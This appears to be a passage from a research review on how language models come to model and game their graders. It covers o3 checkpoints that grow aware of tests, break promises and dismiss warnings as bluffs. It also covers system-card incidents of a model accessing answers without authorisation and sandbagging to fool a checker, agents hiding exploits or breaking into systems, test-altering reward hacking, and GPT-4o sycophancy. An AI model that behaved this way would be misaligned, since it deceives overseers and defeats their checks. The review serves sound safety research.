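Most of the training experiments so far used small models and evaluators that researchers had designed to be exploitable. Developers of large models can also compare checkpoints from their real training runs, as OpenAI did for o3 with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI trained o3, which it released in 2025, to reason at length in writing before answering. The checkpoints come from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and took place before any safety training.

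That run rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks, not for writing answers that people like, so it was not preference optimization in the ordinary sense. It can show whether long training against graders leads a policy to model them, but it is weaker evidence about a chat model trained on ratings.

### Metagaming over one training run

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" to mean a model's "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario". For example, when they gave o3 checkpoints an unsolvable programming task, a late checkpoint reasoned about whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its code and catch its workaround. A model can metagame even if it is wrong about the grader or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

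One kind of metagaming is awareness of alignment tests, where the model recognizes that a scenario is checking whether it behaves well. On such tests, the share of samples in which o3's reasoning showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training run, although the run included no alignment tasks. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming as a whole rose on both kinds of test, so the model had learned something broader than how to spot an alignment test.

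Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether a model's metagaming rose only because its reasoning got longer, since a model that writes more will mention almost everything more often. They used a test that pressures the model to falsify a log of readings that exceed a required limit. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily over the run while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't explain the rise on that test.

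The rise also depended on which scores would block the model's deployment. In another test, the prompt announced an evaluation and warned that a score above a certain threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about being evaluated became much more common over the run. It did not become much more common when the prompt warned that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. If the model had a fixed habit of remarking on evaluations, this reasoning should have increased in both versions. However, the second version also gives the model less to deliberate about, since doing its best also helps it get deployed.

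The model's actions changed less than its reasoning. In one test, the model fills in a private survey that will determine which powers it gets, then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over the run, its reasoning included more and more guesses about what the test might reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often, but successful reward hacking on the training tasks stayed very rare, so a developer who looked only for cheating would have missed most of the change.

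Even a developer who read the reasoning might have missed some of it. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in the run and later came to refer to whoever or whatever was judging the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only by reading extensively by hand.

### Problems with reading the transcripts

Published transcripts can't show how common a behaviour is. Højmark and colleagues, who studied the same run, say theirs are cherry-picked. The percentages for metagaming are better evidence, but they rely on a language model that read the reasoning and labelled the cases. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say a small share of its labels are wrong.

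Critics also object that the definition depends on which facts belong to a prompt's scenario, which prompts rarely state. Someone who asks for working code, for example, may well want the programmer to think about how others will check it. One of the published transcripts comes from a test that quotes a question and asks the model whether the quoted text is part of how developers oversee its behaviour. The late checkpoint answered wrongly. But answering requires thinking about who wrote the quoted text and why, so metagaming here is hard to tell apart from trying to understand the question.

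This objection is fair for prompts like that one, but it is weaker when the task gives the model no reason to think about oversight and its choice still seems to depend on oversight. In another transcript, the instructions forbid using code to work out answers, and the model reasons that it should comply because someone monitoring the conversation would see the code run. Yet written reasoning may not show what caused a choice. Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that in several cases they could not tell from the reasoning why the model misbehaved. To find out whether a model's belief about the grader affects its choices, researchers have to change that belief.

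### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues do this with a method called contrastive synthetic document finetuning. The obvious alternative is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models often treat such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model appeared loyal to users when it sided with them against the grader's stated preference, but it did so because it reasoned that graders would reward siding with users.

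The method changes what the model believes before it sees the task. The researchers describe a fictional world, such as one in which OpenAI's automated code grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A language model breaks the description into facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents for the grader and about 4,600 for the users, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers then train one copy of a checkpoint to predict these documents, much as in pretraining, and a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences. The documents describe what the grader and users prefer but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

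Both copies then write programs for the same prompts. If $R$ is the share of programs with feature $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party, the result is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers the feature and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other party prefers its opposite. If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero.

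The researchers found that they had to give two parties opposing preferences. In early trials, they changed only one party's preference, and models inferred the others' preferences from it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must want to follow the law, so it wrote comprehensions. A helpful model could make the same kind of inference and look reward-seeking.

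### Broken promises early and late in the run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of the o3 run. They used three coding-style choices with no right answer and paired the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in every combination, which required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

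Those other pairings are a weaker control than they seem, because they could miss a simpler explanation, that later checkpoints make more use of what they learn from documents. That would widen a gap only where a model already favours one party, so pairs between which it is indifferent would show nothing. The researchers' memory checks address this more directly. Every checkpoint recalled the preferences about equally well when asked, but later checkpoints mentioned them more often while writing code. On ten of the tests, among the samples with the longest reasoning, about 11% of the late checkpoint's samples mentioned the preferences, compared with 1% of the early one's.

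Højmark and colleagues then counted only the samples whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, though this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on each of the ten tests. They conclude that better recall explains only part of the rise. The gap between the grader and users clearly grew on short programming problems but probably shrank on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

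One test of honesty gives the model a programming task that it can finish only with a restricted tool. To get access, the model must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
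|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

*Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise, from Højmark and colleagues.*

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The same pattern appeared in the test about falsifying a log.

Before seeing any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent.

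Both copies received the same prompts and differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership, so a fixed response to cues in the prompt can't explain these results. The results are therefore good evidence that the late checkpoint used an evaluator model on these tasks. However, training on code might have made anything related to software, including graders, seem more relevant. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so.

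### Models with known goals

To check that the method doesn't point to the grader for every model, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when users opposed the grader.

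The version trained to please users did less well on three other coding tests, where it leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version and not the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users. That is plausible, but it means a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more trustworthy than the size of the gap in a single version. The o3 result is a change of this kind.

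They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks and that had learned to pass by altering the tests. The average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The documents never mentioned altering tests, and learning to alter them would not make a model adopt the grader's preferences about loops. But the much smaller change in the Kimi model suggests that a model can learn to alter its tests while becoming only slightly more reward-seeking.

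### A reward written into the prompt

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) takes a simpler approach to the same o3 run. The user asks for one kind of number, and a stray block of data in the prompt offers a reward for another kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar example, in which the user asks for a random odd number, the block rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint answers 4.

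The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did, however the experimenters worded the instructions. Over the run, the model increasingly exploited hints labeled "score" and "grade" as well as "reward". It did not follow hints labeled "cost" or "loss", so it was not just following any conspicuous piece of data. Late in the run, it could decode a hint written in the notoriously unreadable programming language Brainfuck by reasoning alone, and exploit it.

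Warnings reduced this behaviour but did not end it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt explained that this was misaligned and unwanted. It also did so when the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any answer that violated the user's instructions. In some of these cases, its reasoning dismissed the warning as a bluff.

A policy with an accurate model of its evaluator should usually heed a credible warning. The late checkpoint might have modelled the evaluator as bluffing, or it might have learned a habit of pursuing anything labelled as reward and then found reasons to disregard the warning. The toy environment can't distinguish these explanations, because the hint is both a cue in the prompt and information about the grader. Contrastive documents avoid this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged.

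Betley's *RL creates split personas* (2026) develops the second explanation. Betley argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt, in each kind of context, the values and beliefs that earned reward there. If some coding tasks reward cheating, the model continues to treat cheating as acceptable in similar tasks, even as training on other tasks weakens the belief that it is acceptable in general. A well-behaved model would rarely write that it is about to do something bad, so training has few chances to reinforce such reasoning. It can more easily reinforce an excuse such as "the grader would want this", which fits almost anything. Betley puts the chance that this explains the talk about graders at about 30%.

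The results on coding style are hard to explain as excuses, because using single quotation marks is not misbehaviour. A commenter on Betley's essay added that, by the end of training, reasoning about graders seemed to raise reward even when there was no misbehaviour to justify. But excuses may well account for some of what the transcripts contain. Training can readily produce them, as it did in Khursheed and colleagues' models, which argued that their rules did not apply.

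### Dating the change

Comparing checkpoints can show that a behaviour grew between two points in a run, but not when it began if the earliest checkpoint already has it. This limit applies to o3, whose early checkpoint already had some of the behaviour. That checkpoint's two copies differed by 16 points in how often they broke promises. Both early and late checkpoints searched for or read the grader's code, in up to a third of samples on some tests. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the run reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. The model could have learned some of this from pretraining text about how developers train models, or from an earlier stage of training.

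Neither study reports how surface heuristics developed at the same checkpoints. To find out whether o3 learned them first, researchers would need to track answer length, layout and similar features alongside the grader gap, ideally starting from the pretrained model. Without these measurements, we can't tell whether this run produced the heuristics before the rise in reward-seeking, at the same time, or not at all.

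A single run also can't establish what caused the rise, because a model that trains for longer also sees more tasks and more graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that verbalized metagaming increased in more recent runs too, which makes it less likely that the rise was a quirk of o3. The contrastive method is the better test, but researchers have so far used it to track only one run over the course of training.

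The result is hard to apply to preference optimization, mainly because o3 was trained on a different kind of reward. Headings and an extra paragraph don't help a program pass its tests, so the habits that raters favour probably earned o3 little reward. Its tasks presumably also had many different graders, which favours reasoning about reward in the toy model of *Physics of RL*. A chat model trained against one reward model could keep relying on surface heuristics long after a model like o3 would have begun to follow its graders.

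### After safety training

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before releasing it, with mixed effects on metagaming. In the test about falsifying a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the programming task without a solution, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

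The large fall has two possible explanations, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell apart. The model may have come to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested only checkpoints without safety training, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Measuring the grader gap before and after safety training would help, because the gap doesn't depend on what the model writes.

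Visible metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for it in samples of recent traffic and confirmed the cases by hand. They found it in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These figures come from different models and exclude any metagaming that a model did not put into words.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

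A well-known public example of training on ratings of chat answers is the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had wanted to improve the model's default personality and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who clicks thumbs-up right after an answer can't yet know whether acting on it will turn out well. In Williams and colleagues' simulated-user experiments, the models learned to leave out the risks of an action for a similar reason.

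OpenAI later suspected changes involving users' clicks, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, according to an account quoted by Willison (2025). Together, the changes weakened the company's primary reward signal, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

A small shift of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering version of an answer scores 0.3 points lower on the main reward and 0.2 points higher on a signal based on users' clicks. If the two count equally, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.1 points. If the clicks count double and the scores stay the same, flattery raises it by 0.1. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that begins by flattering users in half of its answers would end up flattering them in 27% of answers in the first case and 73% in the second.

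*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations before release missed the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had asked its testers to concentrate on tone and style but had not told them to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because the results of A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to different versions, were favourable. Users' approval had helped to train the model and then helped to decide whether it was ready, so a policy that had learned to win that approval was likely to pass.

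The model's behaviour counts as tailoring because it reinforced whichever feeling users expressed, such as anger or doubt. A single rule to endorse the user's stated feelings would have been enough to produce this behaviour. OpenAI's explanations describe no test that changed the model's beliefs about the user while keeping the message the same, so the episode is not evidence of an evaluator model.

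The episode also provides little evidence about which behavior develops first. The public saw the finished update to a model that OpenAI had already trained as a chat assistant, but no intermediate checkpoints. The episode shows that further training can strengthen tailoring in such a model. Nobody outside the company can tell whether answers became longer or more heavily formatted before they became more flattering.

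### Grader awareness in newer models

Several system cards from 2026, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks, describe models' awareness of graders. Højmark and colleagues summarize the findings from Anthropic's cards. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about what a hypothetical grader would probably check and adapted their output to it. This happened without special prompting, so in at least that model, open reasoning about graders appeared early in training. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

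The card for Claude Fable 5 contains the strongest of these findings. Linear probes showed that the model internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones. This distinction grew over training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that it was using a model of the evaluator to earn reward. The evidence would be weaker if suppressing an unrelated representation lowered reward as much.

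An incident in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview comes close to evaluator manipulation. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It reasoned about what a checker would notice and designed its answer to mislead that checker. This single incident doesn't show how often the model behaves this way.

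OpenAI's newer models have also targeted graders. When METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the task's secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In August 2026, METR concluded that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they were being scored.

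All of these cases come from training tasks or evaluations, where the model has good reason to expect a grader. But in everyday conversation, some heavy users report that models repeat stock phrases and mannerisms even after agreeing that the user dislikes them. A policy that was modelling the user would drop these habits, so they look like surface heuristics that survived in models capable of much more sophisticated behaviour. The reports are anecdotal, but they fit Højmark and colleagues' view that reward-seeking depends on the kind of input.

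## How model size, pretraining and the amount of feedback change the order

In the o3 run, we can't separate the effect of more updates from that of more tasks and graders. Causes are even harder to separate when we compare two finished models, because the newer one often has more parameters and was trained on more text. Pretraining, model size, the amount of optimization and feedback, and the variety of tasks can each change the order of learning, sometimes in opposite directions, even though people call all of them "scale".

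### What pretraining makes easy to use

A model can represent a feature long before it tends to rely on that feature. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained versions of it on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

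They then fine-tuned every version to sort sentences into two classes, using training data that fitted two rules equally well. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and the word "the" before the word "a". The two rules classified the test sentences differently, so the researchers could see which one a model had adopted.

Most versions could learn each feature when no other feature competed with it, although two of the four grammatical features required about 100 million words of pretraining. But the versions pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface rule. Only the public version favoured grammar with any regularity, and it still often chose the surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule.

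| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly winning with none |

*Results from Warstadt and colleagues, across 20 tasks.*

With more pretraining, models therefore needed less evidence to give up a surface rule. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining, because the researchers considered smaller models for the smaller datasets.

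Sentence length, the standard example of a surface heuristic, was a weak one. Most versions of the model relied on grammar rather than length even without counterexamples, but they relied heavily on whether each word was capitalized, as in a title. The sentences were short and artificial, so this may not hold for chat answers that differ by hundreds of words. The result is still a reason not to assume that a pretrained model will learn length first.

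In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to predict which rule a model will adopt. They trained a model to detect each feature and added up its errors during training, measured in bits. The total is small for a feature that the model quickly learns to detect. Marty and colleagues later used a similar measure for rules.

In one artificial task, the input was a sequence of ten numbers and the shortcut was to check whether it contained a 2. When the intended rule was whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about as hard to detect, the network learned the rule even when only 0.1% of the data were counterexamples to the shortcut. When the rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is about a thousand times harder to detect, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were common.

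Pretrained models followed the same pattern on 20 grammar tasks. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed, with a correlation of −0.82 for BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even if the training data gave them no reason to. These results are correlational because Lovering and colleagues did not change how easy a feature was to extract.

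If the pattern extends to preference optimization, a pretrained language model might need little further training to start using an evaluator model. After training on millions of reviews, arguments and marked essays, it may already represent, while it processes a prompt, who is likely to judge the answer and what would satisfy them. Preference optimization would then only have to connect that representation to the choice of words. Without pretraining, the language model would also have to learn from the judgements alone what kinds of evaluator exist and how they differ.

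But pretraining also makes length, layout and tone easy to represent, and in most of the models that Lovering and colleagues tested, the relative description length of two features predicted behaviour better than the description length of either alone. If pretraining made the descriptions of a surface rule and an evaluator model each ten times shorter, the surface rule could still come first. Under the description-length account, the only change would be that the switch from one to the other came after a tenth as much data.

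The RoBERTa results also show that a model may not use an ability it has. Some versions had the grammatical features available after a million words of text but still didn't prefer them after a billion. A language model that passes false-belief tests might likewise make little use of that ability when it learns from ratings. Researchers could check this by measuring, at successive pretraining checkpoints, how hard it is to extract an answer's length and how hard it is to extract a particular evaluator's preference. No one seems to have published such measurements.

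### Larger models and flattery

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that sycophancy rose with size in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, and that RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes increased it.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found the same trend in Google's PaLM. The researchers described a user with known views to the model and asked it questions with no right answer, such as political ones. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, raised agreement by 26% in the smallest model. None of these increases came from preference optimization.

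Wei and colleagues mention a simple explanation for the effect of size, that larger models are better at working out which option the user would pick. A small model may fail to flatter because it can't tell what would be flattering. Knowing the right answer did little to stop models from agreeing with the user. All but the smallest instruction-tuned model rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time, but all of them tended to accept such sums once the user endorsed them.

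Later studies don't support a general rule about size:

- Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often chat models drop a correct answer when the user objects. Larger models often did so more. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.
- *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested whether playing an agreeable character makes a model more sycophantic, and found no clear relationship with size across 13 models.
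- *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers. A 70-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely.
- *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found a steep fall in sycophancy with size, but only among small models that score pictures of fantasy characters.

A larger model may be better at inferring what the user thinks, which would increase tailoring, and at judging the question, which would reduce it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the test and on how the developer trained the model. None of the four studies changed what a model believed about its evaluator, so even a steady rise with model size would be evidence of tailoring only.

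Reliance on surface rules doesn't reliably decrease with model size either. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in a prompt's worked examples, such as a word that appeared only with one label, and found that larger models relied on them more. The experiment changed no weights, so it tested how models use a prompt, not what they learn in training. It is still evidence against the idea that models simply stop using shortcuts as they get larger.

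### Larger models and awareness of being tested

Recognizing a test comes closer to modelling an evaluator than agreeing with a user does. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that the ability to recognize tests follows a power law in model size, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer of a model, they calculated the average difference in internal activity between prompts about being tested and prompts about real use. This difference gave them a direction, and they kept the layer whose direction best separated 400 new prompts.

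The evidence for the law was limited because three of the four model families in the main analysis contributed only one or two sizes. The researchers also excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, citing earlier work that had found test questions in Qwen's training data.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the measurement with more sizes per family and found no such law. Guessing would score 0.5. In Qwen 2.5, the score rose to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and recovered to 0.75 at 14 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorized the test prompts and found none.

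Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use. The smallest Gemma 2 model was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%. In the Qwen models, asking and measuring the internal signal often gave different results, and the sizes with the clearest signal did no better than chance when asked.

Even a smooth trend would be little evidence that models represent their evaluators. Test prompts and everyday requests use different words, so a direction that separates them may only track vocabulary, a weakness shared by the probes for users' age and education. A model can also recognize a test without knowing what the test rewards. The evidence that larger models can represent other people's beliefs is patchy, but it bears more directly on whether they could model an evaluator.

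### Same training, different families

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to several model families. Each model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. The model also received the program that checked its solution, and could rewrite that program or the puzzle itself.

Two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B and the programming version of Qwen2.5-7B, learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B did not, so being larger did not make cheating more likely.

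The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning on the models that hadn't cheated, but first trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. In about 1.2% of them, o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't solve the puzzle. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in over 96% of test attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is nearly the same size, stayed close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B also stayed close to zero when the researchers removed the cheating examples from the imitation data.

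Smaller models seemed more resistant, since Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time. But this apparent resistance depended on the amount of cheating in the training data. In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time when at least 5% of its 2,000 training examples contained cheating.

The behavior a model had already learned therefore mattered more than its size. The examples also determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always changed the checker so that it accepted anything, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. Neither trick requires a model of the evaluator, because repeating the same edit would work on every puzzle.

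### More optimization against a fixed evaluator

The best-known results on the amount of optimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. They could then measure how the gold score changed as a policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the change fitted

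$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score first rises and then falls, with a peak at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back where it started at about 148. The smaller reward model can report progress throughout. Policies could train for longer before the gold score fell when the reward model was larger, while the size of the policy made little difference to where the peak came.

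The formula describes when optimization starts to do harm, but not how. A policy that pads its answers more and more would produce a curve of this shape, and so might one that has learned what the reward model tends to overlook. Because the curve is smooth, it shows no point where one strategy replaces another. A developer who sees true quality fall while the reward rises knows that the policy is exploiting the evaluator, but would need a different test to find out whether the policy is modelling the evaluator.

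Comparing two related models gives a rougher idea of what heavy optimization does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on long tasks with tools, in which the models could cheat but didn't need to. In one episode, o3 had to search a large log for certain records. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and pretraining. V3 was then trained mainly by imitation, while R1-Zero was trained only by reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model. Thaman found that V3 exploited the grading in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). Thaman also reports rates by task type, but V3's rates, such as 0.4%, are too small to be simple proportions of ten six-step tasks, so the overall gap is more reliable.

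This fits the view that reinforcement learning reinforces exploits, but R1-Zero also wasn't trained on the example conversations that teach a model to behave as an assistant, which could explain part of the difference. Comparing finished models can't show which exploits R1-Zero learned first.

Thaman's harder versions of the tasks show more about when exploits become attractive. They took about twice as many steps to solve honestly, while the ways of cheating stayed the same. Exploits became more common in all 13 models, rising from 11.8% to 19.6% in o3 and from zero to 1.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had already been trained, so these results show what they chose to do rather than what they learned, but the same pressure operates during training. In Wu and Tang's coding experiment, too, models returned to altering the tests when they could not earn enough reward honestly.

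### Predicting when an exploit takes over

If a policy's starting habits determine what reinforcement learning amplifies, an exploit's initial frequency should predict when it takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested this with 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They recorded the first training step at which at least half the attempts exploited a loophole.

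The step at which the loophole came to dominate a policy did not depend only on how often the policy exploited it at the start. Some policies that exploited it more often at the start took longer to reach that step. The learning rate and the order of the problems also mattered. The loophole tended to dominate sooner in runs that began with easy problems, perhaps because the hard problems then came together at the end, when honest solutions were too rare to compete.

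Making more attempts at each problem also brought the takeover forward, and simple arithmetic suggests why. If a policy uses an exploit in 0.5% of its attempts, the chance that 16 attempts include at least one exploit is

$$1 - 0.995^{16} \approx 7.7\%$$

With 64 attempts, the chance that the exploit turns up is 27%. Training can only reinforce an exploit that turns up, so more attempts partly make up for a low starting frequency. The same should apply when the policy only occasionally reasons about its grader.

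Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the chance of a correct solution, an exploit or some other failure on each problem. It uses earlier runs to estimate how a reward for an outcome on one problem changes the chances on all the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict eight kinds of run with the larger one. Its predictions of the median takeover step were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when five actual runs of each kind were used to predict five others. One of the eight kinds had no error under either method, probably because its runs never reached the threshold, and this lowers both average errors.

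The small model's runs predicted the larger model's, which is some evidence that the dynamics don't change much between these two sizes. But the range is narrow, and neither model is close to the size at which researchers have seen models reason openly about graders.

One of the loopholes let the policy earn full reward by passing the examples shown in the prompt. At first, most of the programs that passed only those examples were faulty attempts at a real solution, and few hardcoded the expected outputs. Hardcoding still took over, presumably because it worked more reliably. A rare strategy can thus displace a common one that earns the same reward when it works. A model of the evaluator could spread in the same way if it earned reward more reliably than surface heuristics do, but nobody has observed that here.

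### More feedback

More training does not necessarily mean more judgements, so the amount of feedback has to be tested separately. For tailoring, Blank and colleagues come closest to doing this. They studied the training of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and found that DPO increased the share of correct answers the model abandoned under pressure, from 12% to 32%.

The preference data did not obviously teach the model to concede. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every winning answer and Qwen3-0.6B every losing one. Training on that half alone raised the share to 35%, and swapping the winners and losers lowered it to 0.6%. The trained model seems to have learned the larger Qwen model's readiness to concede from slight differences spread across ordinary answers.

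Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect, so the signal was not concentrated in a few examples. The scaling curves for sycophancy resembled those for preference learning. But a fixed rule picked the winners in the half of the data that the two Qwen models wrote, so that half contained no evaluator for the model to represent. Training on preference data can therefore increase tailoring without bringing a policy closer to modeling an evaluator.

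To test the description-length crossover directly, researchers could train separate policies on different numbers of judgements from evaluators with known tastes, keeping the number of updates the same. They would then measure each policy's use of length and its response to changed beliefs about the evaluator. Marty and colleagues did this for colour and shape in image experiments, but there seems to be no equivalent for language models and evaluators.

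### More kinds of task and evaluator

No one appears to have directly tested the prediction that variety favours evaluator modelling. Researchers would need to vary the number of tasks or evaluators while keeping total training fixed, then change the policy's representation of who is judging. The critical number of environments in *Physics of RL* comes from a toy model.

The description-length account gives a second reason to expect an effect. Marty and colleagues argue that more diverse training environments can reduce the data a model needs to abandon a shortcut, because the shortcut then predicts less well than the alternative. Suppose some graders pick the longer answer 80% of the time and others pick the shorter one 80% of the time. If 90% of comparisons come from the first kind, always preferring the longer answer is right 74% of the time. A rule that also accounts for the grader is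 right 80% of the time and encodes each comparison in about 0.105 fewer bits. If that rule takes 200 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 1,900 comparisons. With equal numbers of comparisons from both kinds of grader, length alone predicts nothing, and the grader rule gives the shorter total after about 720.

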